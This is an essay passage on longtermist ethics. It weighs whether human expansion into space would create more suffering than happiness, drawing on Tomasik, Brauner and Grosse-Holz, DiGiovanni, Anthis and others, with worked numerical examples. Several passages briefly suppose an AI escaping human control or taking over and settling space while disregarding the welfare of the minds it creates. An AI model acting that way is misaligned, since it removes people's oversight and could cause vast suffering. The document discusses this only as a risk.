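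Making other planets habitable for animals could multiply suffering. This scenario needs no unproven assumptions about which things can feel, since many animals clearly do. But Tomasik cites estimates that making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, and he expects digital minds as intelligent as humans, which wouldn't need breathable air, within a few hundred. He thinks deliberately sending life to other star systems is the bigger long-term danger, although many people might not support it.

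Simulations could contain far more suffering beings. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn how common intelligent aliens are, and a detailed enough simulation could include animals that really feel pain. Military planners might simulate battles to predict how a war would go. Others might want simulated nature for its beauty, or simulated pets. Any of these people could cause suffering without wanting to, if they had enough computing power and a reason to make their simulations detailed.

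Tomasik's third possibility is suffering subroutines, which are parts of a larger program that might feel something like pain. Programmers already train software by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. If very advanced systems relied on huge numbers of components that learned this way, any that resembled the pain systems in our brains closely enough might suffer. The motive for building such systems would be profit. This scenario is more speculative than the others because nobody knows what would make part of a program feel anything, and for the same reason some subroutines could be happy.

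An AI that escaped human control could do all of this too. Tomasik doubts that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a common example in philosophy, would end suffering by eliminating animals. It would need robots, mines and scientific research, and it might experiment on sentient creatures.

A near miss in designing an AI's goals could be worse than a complete failure. An AI built just to make paperclips would create minds only when they were useful for that goal. But if engineers wanted an AI to fill space with flourishing people, and got it to value human-like minds but gave it the wrong measure of flourishing, it would create as many minds as it could, whether or not their lives were bearable. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely this is.

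Space settlement could also reduce suffering. Pearce hopes our descendants will launch cosmic rescue missions to find and help animals suffering on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and Pearce suspects that life is extremely rare. Tomasik adds that environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone. Even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals, he would expect settlement to increase total suffering, because life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy and computers could use much more.

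Humans might also do some good by settling places that crueller aliens would otherwise have taken. Tomasik works through a simple case. Suppose alien settlement would have a value of −1, settlement guided by human compassion would have a value of −0.5, and there is a 50% chance that compassion loses control of our settlement, making it as bad as the aliens'. The expected value of our going is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75.

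If we stay at home and aliens come with probability *P*, the expected value is −*P*. Going is therefore better only if *P* is above 75%, which Tomasik finds hard to believe. The figures are invented, and he admits that different figures could reverse the result.

Overall, he thinks there is about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or posthumans would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still think colonisation worthwhile. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, points out that more people will almost inevitably mean more suffering, since nearly every life includes some. Gottlieb would call this a suffering catastrophe only if lives were vastly worse on the whole than they would otherwise have been.

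Gottlieb discusses an example from the writer Marko Kovic. Ten billion people live on Earth about as well as we do, while two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems and half a million on Mars suffer from bone disease and radiation damage. Total suffering is higher than it would be if everyone had stayed on Earth. Gottlieb thinks that if the settlers' lives are still worth living, this world is better under most reasonable moral theories. Tomasik would reject that moral judgment even if he accepted the same facts.

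### Suffering as a by-product

In most of Tomasik's scenarios nobody intends the suffering, and factory farming is a precedent. People want cheap meat that tastes good, and crowding animals into sheds is the cheapest way to produce it. Gottlieb doubts that the industry exists because people enjoy seeing pigs and chickens suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that technology has made human treatment of animals worse, despite all it has done for human welfare.

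Gottlieb is more hopeful about where technology is going. If factories could grow meat from cells at a lower price, people would get the meat they want and animal suffering would serve no purpose. Space settlement might help, because raising cows there would be impractical and settlers would have a strong reason to improve the alternatives. He thinks much of the suffering caused by efficiency could disappear in a similar way once painless methods become cheaper.

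The argument works for meat if engineers can match its taste and price, which has been hard. Pearce, who has campaigned against animal farming for decades, said in 2025 that cultured meat was reaching supermarkets painfully slowly and that factory farming was still spreading. He expects the alternatives to outcompete farmed meat later this century, and thinks people will then find it easy to ban the remaining animal farming because they will give up nothing by doing so.

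Gottlieb's optimism is harder to extend to digital minds. An animal's feelings add nothing to its meat, so a producer loses nothing by making meat without them. But if an unpleasant learning signal turned out to make software work better, removing the suffering would make the product worse. Suffering programs would also be easier to overlook than suffering pigs, because a program makes no noise and may look the same from outside whether or not it suffers.

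### Cruelty and threats

Some people want others to suffer. Revenge, sadism and fanaticism have produced many of history's atrocities, and powerful technology would let a few cruel people do much more harm. A torturer today can hurt only so many victims before they die or somebody intervenes. If minds ran on computers, one person with private hardware might copy a victim thousands of times and torture each copy. Pearce hopes parents will gradually remove the desire to dominate from the human genome, but that would not help anyone in the meantime.

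People who don't enjoy cruelty might still threaten it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, if only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other could extort concessions by threatening to create suffering. For example, a power that wants another's territory could threaten to create a billion tormented digital minds unless it gets its way. The threat works only because the other side cares about such minds. If that side refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat to make future ones more believable, and the digital minds would suffer even though neither side wanted suffering for its own sake.

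Threatening to make digital minds suffer requires cheap digital minds, rival powers that can't restrain each other, and at least one leader willing to carry out the threat. A firm reputation for never giving in to threats would remove much of the incentive to make them. Even so, such threats could be unusually dangerous because they target what compassionate people most want to avoid. Accidental suffering might be mild, but someone making a threat has a reason to make the suffering as bad as possible.

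### Would settling space lead to endless war?

Torres argued in 2018 that space settlement would make violent conflict almost unavoidable. Settlers on different worlds would adapt to different conditions and modify themselves in different ways, until they became separate species with separate ideologies. They would have trouble understanding or trusting one another, and no government could police a galaxy the way a state can keep the peace among its citizens on Earth. Each civilisation would then have reason to fear its neighbours and to arm against them, and some might attack first. Torres concluded that the result would be suffering on an astronomical scale.

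Distance gives the argument a firmer basis than pessimism about human nature. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who looked at the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and suggested that a government can function only if messages take no longer than about three months each way and armies no longer than six. Since nothing travels through space faster than light, the three-month limit confines a single government to a radius of about a quarter of a light-year. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so Earth could govern Mars, but even the closest interstellar colony would have to govern itself.

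The political scientist Daniel Deudney similarly argues that space expansion would bring new wars, tyrannies and dangerous technologies. Gottlieb replies mainly to Deudney but suspects his reply works equally well against Torres. He asks whether each danger would be worse if humanity expanded into space than if it stayed on Earth. People will probably redesign their bodies and minds wherever they live, and isolated laboratories in space might make the research safer. Settlers could turn asteroids into weapons, but bases throughout the solar system would also make it easier to deflect those that would naturally hit us.

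This reply succeeds against the claim that space creates dangers we could otherwise avoid, but it does less to answer Torres's point about government. A divided Earth can still negotiate treaties and punish people who break them, while colonies separated by light-years could hardly do either. Gottlieb accepts that this may be a real problem and gives the example of *The Expanse*, a series of novels in which people born in the asteroid belt come to see Earth's population as alien and bombard the planet.

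Yet the distances that prevent government also make conquest difficult. An army sent to another star might take decades to arrive, and whatever it captured would be almost useless to the people who sent it. Torres's argument also depends on the wars causing prolonged misery. A weapon that destroyed a settlement instantly would be disastrous but cause less suffering than a long occupation. Interstellar war is a serious possibility, but Torres's near certainty seems too strong given how little anyone knows about the weapons, motives and minds involved.

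### When competition removes what people value

A peaceful future could also become worthless. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom considers what happens if minds can copy and edit themselves while competing for resources. Some might spend time on friendship, music and play, while others do nothing but work and reproduce. If those pleasures don't help a mind compete, the workers will gradually replace the others, even though nobody attacks anyone or chooses that outcome.

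A small disadvantage in growth can eventually leave a group with a tiny share of total wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on enjoyment and grows by 9%. After 500 years, the first group is about 96 times as rich as the second, which has only about 1% of their combined wealth. The numbers are invented, but any difference in growth rates has the same effect if it lasts long enough.

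Bostrom also considers minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules. They might end up with no conscious experience, in a civilisation that builds and invents for nobody's benefit. Someone who wants a flourishing future would consider this nearly as bad as extinction, while someone who cares only about suffering might be relieved. If the minds remained conscious and were miserable, everyone would have reason to prefer extinction.

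Competition can produce valuable traits such as human love and humour, which evolved presumably because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom worries that the conditions that rewarded these traits may not last. He proposes a singleton, a single agency, such as a world government, powerful enough to control evolution throughout the civilisation. It could tax the ruthless and support the rest. Tomasik points out that a singleton might have bad values, and that fear of alien rivals could push even a good one to build powerful successors whose goals it couldn't check.

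### One worker, a million copies

Digital minds show how much depends on how people use a technology. Suppose a company uploads an accountant and the upload is conscious. If the company runs a million copies, each at 100 times human speed, together they live through 100 million years of experience each calendar year, which is more than the population of Germany does.

Suppose the law treats each copy as a person. The company needs consent before it makes one, can't delete one against its will, and has to provide leisure and decent pay. The copies never go hungry or get old, and they can adjust their own moods with a software update. Pearce's gradients of well-being might take centuries to reach every biological human, but they could spread through this population in an afternoon. If each copy's life is worth +1 a year on some scale of welfare, the company's computers add 100 million units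 of welfare every year.

Declaring rights for copied minds would not be enough to protect them. If every copy were free to make more copies, the population could grow until wages barely covered electricity, and the competition that Bostrom describes would begin. Lawmakers would have to limit copying or guarantee each new mind an income, and enforce these rules in every country where the minds could run.

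Suppose the copies have no legal protection. The company can test thousands of slightly different versions, keep the one that works hardest and delete the rest. If fear of deletion improves performance, it will end up with a million frightened accountants. It can restore each of them every morning to the same rested state, so that none remembers the day before and none complains. The managers don't have to be cruel to do this, just as people don't have to be cruel to buy cheap chicken. At −1 a year, the same computers produce 100 million units of bad.

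Even unprotected workers might be happy. Pearce says hyperthymic people are characteristically energetic and productive, and a company might find that cheerful accountants make fewer mistakes. But their happiness would last only as long as it was profitable, because the company could replace them with a slightly more efficient version that was miserable or felt nothing.

All of this would be irrelevant if digital minds can't be conscious, and Pearce thinks they can't. A conscious mind somehow binds many separate sensations into one experience, and he believes this depends on quantum effects in the brain that ordinary computers lack. If he is right, the accountants would count for zero in both cases. He admits that this is a minority view, that an experiment could refute it, and that his whole project would change if it did. If lawmakers accepted his view and it was wrong, they would leave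 a million people without protection. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen considers whether beings with no capacity for welfare might still matter because they are autonomous. Autonomy could give them rights, but it wouldn't add to the total suffering.

The rules and motives around the machines create the difference between the two cases, and the machines themselves determine how large it is. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that if we add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity comes from scenarios in which our descendants colonise space. A civilisation that used a star's full energy output could run vastly more minds than any planet could support. None of the accountants would exist on an Earth without the technology. With a thousand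 times as many computers, they would together live through 100 billion years every year, good ones if they were protected and bad ones if they were not.

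## Is survival better than extinction in expectation?

Anyone who wants to protect humanity needs some estimate of whether a future in space would contain more good than bad. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in detail that survival is better in expectation. They take the total view, on which new happy lives count as gains. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good on most views of this kind, though its value ranges from roughly neutral to enormous.

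They judge the future by our reflected preferences, meaning what we would want after an ideal process of learning and thinking, so they don't assume that present-day values are correct. Their case combines several considerations, and critics have challenged each one. One is option value, the benefit of leaving the decision to wiser descendants, though they think this benefit is fairly small.

### If the present simply spread into space

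If humanity as we know it settled other planets and took its animals along, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human lives there would probably be good. When researchers ask Americans how happy they are at random moments, the average answer is about 65 out of 100, and suicide accounts for under 2% of deaths in the United States. But people may keep living bad lives because they have children or fear death. In a 2021 rebuttal, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that the Gallup World Poll, a major source of data on life satisfaction, leaves out people in institutions such as prisons and psychiatric hospitals.

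Animals seem to fare worse than humans. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. Wild animals' lives are harder to judge, but for every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. If small animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and each one matters even a little, their suffering could easily outweigh the wellbeing of everyone else.

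Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model to add all this up. The total is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The sign changes because the square root gives animals with small brains more weight relative to humans. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and a small insect's has perhaps 100,000, so one human counts as much as a million insects by neuron count, but only as much as a thousand by square root.

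In one hypothetical case, settled planets have 100,000 insects per person, a human life is worth +1, and an insect's life is as bad, for its weight, as a human's is good. If lives are weighted by neuron count, the insects contribute −0.1 per person and the total is +0.9. If they are weighted by the square root of neuron count, the insects contribute −100 and the total is −99. At 100 million insects per person, the lowest estimate of today's ratio, the total would be −99 even with weighting by neuron count. The hopeful result therefore also requires the human population to grow much faster than the insect population. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of animals to humans to fall, but they list the number of insects among several low-confidence assumptions that could reverse the answer.

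Like Gottlieb and Pearce, they expect factory farming to shrink. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause. That prediction would have been badly wrong, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to think factory farming will be the last such surprise.

DiGiovanni argues that our descendants might create many more wild animals, in reply to Pearce's point that only people could ever help them, which may seem to give pessimists a reason to keep humanity alive. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants will fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or run simulations on that scale, the expected number of extra animals equals the number on Earth. Even a guaranteed end to wild-animal suffering here would then only offset the expected suffering of the extra animals. This calculation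 assumes that remote chances count in full proportion to the numbers at stake. If they do, remote chances of wonderful futures count too, though that won't reassure the people whose view DiGiovanni is defending, who give suffering priority over happiness.

The answer may be different if humanity never leaves Earth. So far, our main effect on wild animals has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay as an exercise, cite an estimate that the average person prevents about 14 million insect-years of life each year. That is a strong reason to want people around if insects' lives are bad, but an enormous loss if they are good.

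### Why kindness might command more resources than cruelty

The present is unlikely to spread into space unchanged, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz also ask what the people or machines running the future will want for others. These future agents have parallel preferences if they want what we would want after reflection, anti-parallel preferences if they value exactly what we would disvalue, and orthogonal preferences if they care only about things that wouldn't matter to us.

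Parallel preferences are plausible because our descendants will probably know more than we do and have longer to think. If they don't reflect, or if an AI takes over, the resulting preferences could be almost anything, but very few possible preferences are the exact reverse of ours. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, for example, has no particular preference against people flourishing.

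Most humans would prefer others to be happy if it required no sacrifice from them, though some enjoy cruelty. Laws further favor kindness over cruelty by forbidding people to hurt each other while leaving them free to help. If 5% of a society wanted to torment some powerless group and 95% objected, fewer than 5% would probably get to do it.

Competition could weed out altruists, as in Bostrom's scenario of minds that only work and reproduce. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite two replies. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks that competition among far-sighted agents rewards patience more than selfishness, because a patient altruist will gather resources and guard against ruthless rivals just as a selfish agent would, to do the most good later. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argues that people who want to create happiness would lose very little ground in a race to settle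 space, because they could settle first and create happiness afterwards. If their ships were slower by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years.

Tomasik accepts Christiano's logic but doubts it will matter much in practice. Humane values have only mild control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

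If altruists keep some influence, they could do a great deal of good. Someone who wants happy minds for their own sake will make them as happy as possible, and a sadist will make minds suffer as much as possible. Either would produce far more feeling per unit of resources than someone running a factory. If altruists control many more resources than sadists, deliberate happiness should outweigh deliberate misery, even if most of the future's resources go to neither. This is the main reason Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic. Their argument requires the good futures to contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, but it doesn't require most futures to be good.

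### When harm is a side-effect

Slave owners usually wanted cheap labour rather than misery, but the harm they did far outweighed their gains. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point about factory farming and war, and accept that such side-effects could be devastating in the future. A rich civilisation might create digital workers and simulated animals as tools. These could vastly outnumber the people in charge and might be unable to protect themselves.

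These side-effects could cancel out the value of deliberately created happiness even if they did little harm per unit of resources. Suppose that out of every 1,000 units of resources, 40 go to making minds as happy as possible, 1 goes to making minds as miserable as possible, and 959 go to everything else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the same 40-to-1 ratio in one of their rough estimates, but the rest of the example is invented. If each unit used for happiness is worth +1 and each unit used for misery is worth −1, the total is +39. The other 959 units would cancel this out if they were worth about −0.04 each on average, which is only 4% of the harm done by a unit used for misery.

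Side-effects might well stay below that level. Minds designed for happiness could be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing it than minds designed for work. Evolution may also have made pain more intense than pleasure, partly because an animal can lose all its future offspring to one injury but can never gain as much from one meal. Such reasons needn't apply to digital minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore suspect that a little concern for digital workers would remove most of their suffering while keeping most of their output.

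That is less reassuring than it sounds, because people could already spare farmed animals a lot of suffering at modest cost and mostly haven't. DiGiovanni expects powerful people to treat powerless beings badly whenever it is even slightly convenient. The two sides also disagree about how the powerful will treat each other. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space will be good at cooperating. DiGiovanni replies that game theory shows even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

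Cultures that want to spread life tend to outlast cultures that don't, so people in the far future will probably favour more life and tend to think it good. Their values could be a careful refinement of what most people believe today and still lead to a world that someone who prioritises reducing suffering would reject.

### Are good worlds harder to build than bad ones?

The calculation above assumes that a unit of resources buys as much happiness as misery. DiGiovanni questions whether people who think value is complex should accept this. They think a good life needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and real contact with the world as well as pleasure, and that a world lacking even one of these may be worth little. Suffering needs no such combination to be very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of only intense, mindless pleasure with one of only intense physical pain. The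 first may be good, but surely not very good, while the second is far worse than nothing.

Suppose someone thinks a very good world needs five things, each with an independent 70% chance of being present. All five would be present in only about 17% of futures. The other 83% may contain little that this person values, along with any suffering that arises as a by-product. So many futures could be bad even if hardly anyone wants a bad one, because good futures are difficult to achieve.

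The five things wouldn't really be independent, though, because people who understood what makes life good and wanted to provide it would try to provide all of them together. The objection is therefore strongest for futures where nobody is aiming at a good world, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz already expect little value from those. It does suggest that success would take a lot of resources. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any pleasant experience they liked. Someone who would refuse to plug into it can't see much value in vast numbers of blissful simulations, and real societies of digital people would take far more computing power. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can ignore most of this problem.

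### Who would take our place?

So far, extinction has been assigned a value of zero. But if humans died out, the descendants of surviving animals would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve a technological civilisation, and aliens might also reach our part of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that the chance of another civilisation settling this region is about 30%.

They expect that we would prefer a human future to this alternative, because our reflected preferences probably depend partly on human culture and human brains. Several readers of an early draft disagreed, saying that their own reflected preferences wouldn't depend on being human.

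To show what replacement implies, Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, who thinks that human settlement of space would be bad on balance, and Chris, who thinks it would be good. As an example of their formula with invented figures, suppose any settlement, human or not, produces 100 units of value and disvalue combined, and non-humans achieve only half our ratio of value to disvalue. If Ana expects humans to produce 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, she should expect 25 and 75 from non-humans. The table also includes a more hopeful version of Chris.

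| | Value and disvalue from humans | Net value of human settlement | Net value of non-human settlement | Value of extinction, with a 30% chance of replacement | Value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 and 60 | −20 | −50 | −15 | −5 |
| Chris | 60 and 40 | +20 | −14.3 | −4.3 | +24.3 |
| More hopeful Chris | 80 and 20 | +60 | +33.3 | +10 | +50 |

Considering replacement raises the value Ana puts on preventing extinction from −20 to −5, a move of 15 points towards preventing it. Chris moves about 4 points in the same direction, and the more hopeful Chris moves 10 points the other way. A pessimist always becomes less opposed to preventing extinction, because a replacement worse than a bad future is also bad. An optimist can move either way, because a replacement worse than a good future may be good or bad. Someone torn equally between the two outlooks should therefore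 become more favourable to preventing extinction.

Ana still favors extinction. She would favor survival only if non-human settlement were more than 3.3 times as bad as ours (1 divided by the 30% chance of replacement), and in the example it is only 2.5 times as bad. DiGiovanni, who works out this condition, adds that the replacements would arrive late. New intelligent animals might take millions of years to evolve and aliens might take billions to get here, by which time the expansion of the universe would have put more galaxies out of reach. If they could settle only half as much space as we could, their settlement would have to be nearly seven times as bad per region for Ana to favor survival.

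It is hard to say whether humans are better than the average technological species, because we have seen only one. People have gradually extended moral concern beyond their own tribes to all of humanity, and partly to other animals. They have also committed genocides and invented factory farming, and the anthropologist Richard Wrangham finds that humans show an unusual amount of planned aggression for a primate. We can't infer much from this record about how aliens would behave.

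An optimist who expects aliens to do roughly as well as we would, and to take most of the same territory, has much less reason to treat human extinction as uniquely terrible. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* concludes that discovering morally valuable aliens should make people who care about the long term more open to volatile strategies. Technologies that might either destroy us or bring about a utopia, such as AI and biotechnology, would look more attractive because human extinction would no longer mean losing everything. But this argument works only if the disaster stays on Earth, and an AI that escaped our control could spread through the same space that the aliens would have used.

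AI also makes an empty universe less plausible. An AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself, and might create digital minds without caring how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a future based on human values would be better on nearly every moral view, which gives pessimists like Ana an extra reason to support work on AI alignment. DiGiovanni very tentatively disagrees, suggesting that an AI with goals unlike ours might cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

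### Could our descendants rescue anyone?

Pearce hopes that our descendants will rescue suffering animals on other planets. This possibility gives even someone who sees no value in creating happy people a reason to want humanity to survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention stranger possibilities, such as fundamental physics involving some kind of feeling. They expect most of the value to come from discoveries nobody has thought of yet. People have only recently begun to worry about wild animals or the far future, so it would be surprising if we had already found everything that matters.

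They support this with a rough estimate, which they call a set of wild guesses. Consider only the resources that people will spend either on altruism or on deliberately making things worse. They assume that:

- altruism will receive about 40 times as much as its opposite
- there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about
- if it does, altruists will spend 25% of their resources on reducing what is bad about it.

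Deliberate harm then uses about 2.5% of the resources. Rescue uses 20% of 25% of nearly all the rest, or about 5% of the total. If a given amount of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create, humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this an upper bound, since there may not be that much suffering to relieve.

DiGiovanni accepts every number except the ratio of 40 to 1, and thinks that 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume. Deliberate harm would then use 10% of the resources and rescue would use only 4.5%, so humanity would do more harm than good. Humanity would do more good than harm only if the ratio were above about 21 to 1, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish whether it will be that high in the far future. DiGiovanni also suspects that much of what our descendants consider help would increase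 suffering, for example if they found a struggling alien species and tried to make it more numerous.

A bigger weakness is that the estimate counts only deliberate harm. It leaves out digital workers, simulated animals and anyone else who might suffer as a by-product of activities with other purposes. A fair comparison would weigh the successful rescues against that suffering too, so someone who cares mainly about suffering would be unwise to support human survival based on these figures alone.

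### Benefits along the way

Efforts to prevent extinction also help to prevent lesser catastrophes. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz share Althaus and Gloor's fear that the survivors would rebuild with worse values. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these lesser catastrophes is half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction itself.

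Christiano is less worried. He thinks a civilisation that successfully rebuilt would recover most of Earth's potential for good, because he expects any society that keeps reflecting on its morals to reach decent values eventually. Whether he is right depends on how much our present values are the result of luck.

Economics offers another reason to worry about lesser catastrophes. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* describes standard models in which people decide how many children to have based on the amount of capital per worker. If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, that ratio stays the same, so birth rates don't rise to make up the loss. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would then make every later generation a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. Preventing it would save as many expected future lives as eliminating a 10%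 risk of extinction.

This contradicts Parfit's assumption that the survivors of a catastrophe could recover. Populations do recover in the Malthusian model, in which scarce resources limit their growth. But if the other models are more accurate, people who want as many good lives as possible have no special reason to focus on preventing extinction.

Preventing extinction also tends to require cooperation. Many of the worst risks come from technologies that would let a single country or group start a global disaster, so governments need treaties and systems for detecting new diseases early. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that a more peaceful world will also avoid some of the worst futures in which humanity survives.

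DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable but points out that someone who mainly wants more of it should usually promote it directly. Reducing AI risk also brings much less of the benefit that comes from preventing lesser catastrophes, because an AI takeover would be more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors. Some pessimists may see an advantage in a lesser catastrophe, since it might slightly reduce the chance that anyone ever settles space. DiGiovanni still sees promise in preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation.

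These side benefits can change a person's overall verdict. Aaron Bergman, a critic who wrote with Pilz, gave only a 30% chance that lowering extinction risk would be good if nothing else changed, but 75% for the actions people actually take to reduce it, considered together. Most of that confidence came from work on AI alignment, which he thinks also reduces the risk of astronomical suffering.

### Twelve more reasons for hope and fear

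Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies extend moral concern to new groups. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), he criticizes Brauner and Grosse-Holz for considering too few arguments. He lists six general reasons to expect a good future and six to expect a bad one, without defending either side.

| Reasons for hope | Reasons for fear |
|---|---|
| Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a terrible record of harming people and animals |
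| People tend to want good outcomes more than bad ones | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution can favour altruism | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Beings who can suffer may have the power to protect themselves | Beings who can suffer may be powerless |
| Cooperation benefits those who take part | People can use the suffering of others as a threat |
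| Our descendants may discover moral truths and act on them | Greater wealth often fails to make people happier |

Anthis lists obvious weaknesses alongside many of the entries. Past moral progress has mostly helped humans, and the minds that matter most in the future may be nothing like us. Material progress has not clearly made people happier. In the General Social Survey, Americans' reported happiness barely changed between 1972 and 2022, apart from a fall during the Covid-19 pandemic. On the pessimistic side, people may rarely have to carry out a threat for it to work.

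The arguments also overlap. Factory farming seems to show that great suffering can occur without anyone intending it, which would make good intentions less reassuring. But humans could end it and choose not to, so it could also count as an intended harm. Anthis warns against counting the same evidence twice and tries to divide it among the arguments it supports.

He scored each argument on how strongly it supports a positive or negative future, then tried several ways of combining his scores and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages are how often the calculations gave each result, not how likely each future is.

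The exercise is useful for people who have considered only the hopeful items on the list, and Anthis says most of the longtermists he has spoken to had never explicitly considered the question. But the totals depend on subjective scores and on how one combines them. It is also unclear what common unit one could use to add the history of human progress to the danger of threats. Anthis himself advises treating all such estimates very skeptically.

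He concludes that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive, which he thinks it would have to be for preventing extinction to come first. This conflicts less than it may seem with Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that the value is positive, since it could easily be positive without being highly positive. The clearest conflict is over views that place great value on creating happy lives, under which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the value is probably extremely high.

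### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, even if nobody can settle them yet. People with identical values could disagree about whether altruists will control 40 times as many resources as sadists or only 10 times as many, whether aliens exist, or whether pain would make digital workers more productive. Better evidence could in principle resolve these disagreements.

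Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about what was going to happen. Anthis imagines an AI that fills the universe with minds whose lives contain a little pleasure and a little boredom. We could have a complete description of those minds and still disagree about whether their lives were slightly better or slightly worse than nothing. We could likewise disagree about whether a life of simple pleasure is very good or only mildly good.

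The moral weight of an insect involves both kinds of question. Whether an insect can feel pain, and how intensely, is a factual question, but how many faint pains would be as bad as one severe pain is a moral question that we can't answer by counting neurons.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that moral views affect their result. They say their conclusion is weakest under a moral view that gives great priority to suffering, is very unlikely to change on reflection, and differs from what most other people would want. Even under that view, they think efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI would be roughly neutral, largely because those efforts have side benefits.

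Without those benefits, moral weights alone can reverse the answer. In the earlier example, 40 units of resources go to deliberate happiness and 1 goes to deliberate misery. If nothing else in that future matters, someone who gives happiness and misery equal weight would value it at +39, while someone who thinks a unit of misery matters 50 times as much as a unit of happiness would value it at −10.

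## How much happiness can outweigh suffering?

Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether survival would be good. Suppose both expect a future with 95 happy lives, worth +1 each, and 5 lives of suffering, worth −1 each. Extinction counts as zero. One person subtracts 5 from 95 and thinks the future is well worth having. The other thinks about what the five people go through and would rather that none of the hundred existed.

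### Giving suffering extra weight

The optimist holds a symmetric total view, on which each unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness. A future with 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering is then worth 95 − 5 = 90. If a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, that future is worth 95 − 5*w*, which falls to zero when *w* is 19.

| Weight on suffering | Value of the example | Share of suffering at which a future breaks even |
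|---|---|---|
| 1 | +90 | 50% |
| 4 | +75 | 20% |
| 10 | +45 | 9% |
| 19 | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | −405 | 1% |

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions a draft estimate of 4 to 10, which allows for his uncertainty about which moral view is right. At those weights, the future in the example is still clearly good. But if suffering made up 10 of the 100 units instead of 5, someone who used a weight of 10 would value the future at 90 − 100 = −10. Someone with a weight of 10 therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of the amount of suffering than someone with a weight of 1 to reach the right verdict by their own standards.

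A weight on suffering also means little without a defined unit. If a unit of suffering is the amount a well-informed person would accept in return for a unit of happiness, it already reflects that person's view of how bad suffering is, so multiplying by 10 would count that view twice. If units measure only a feeling's intensity and duration, the weight is a separate moral judgement. Mogensen suggests that it may be a judgement about what makes an individual life go well, so that someone with equal amounts of pleasure and pain would have a bad life overall.

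Prioritarians give extra weight to bad lives for another reason. They think a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, which implies that a life at −1 subtracts more value than a life at +1 adds. If good lives counted for 0.8 each and bad ones for −1.5, the example would be worth 76 − 7.5 = 68.5.

These calculations assume that happiness keeps adding value however much of it there is. Suppose instead that happiness can never add more than 1,000 units, while suffering can subtract any amount. The happiness in the example is far below the cap, so the example is still good overall. A future with the same proportions but a million times as many people would be worth at most 1,000 − 5,000,000 units, which is terrible.

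MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse find that views of this kind are extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering. They imagine a civilisation spread around 10^22 stars that uses one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad things. If a good society around a single star is halfway to the cap on goods, and an equal cap applies to bads, this civilisation achieves less than half the value it could have had. A view could avoid this result by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap. But then a tiny change in the balance could turn a vast future from one no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one, which they find strange.

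### Spreading the same happiness over more lives

Some philosophers think that adding a person improves the world only if the person's life is better than some critical level above zero. They often hold this view to avoid the repugnant conclusion, since on this view adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse. To value a future, we subtract the critical level *c* from each person's welfare and add up the results. The example is worth 90 − 100*c*, so it is good if *c* is below 0.9 and bad if *c* is higher.

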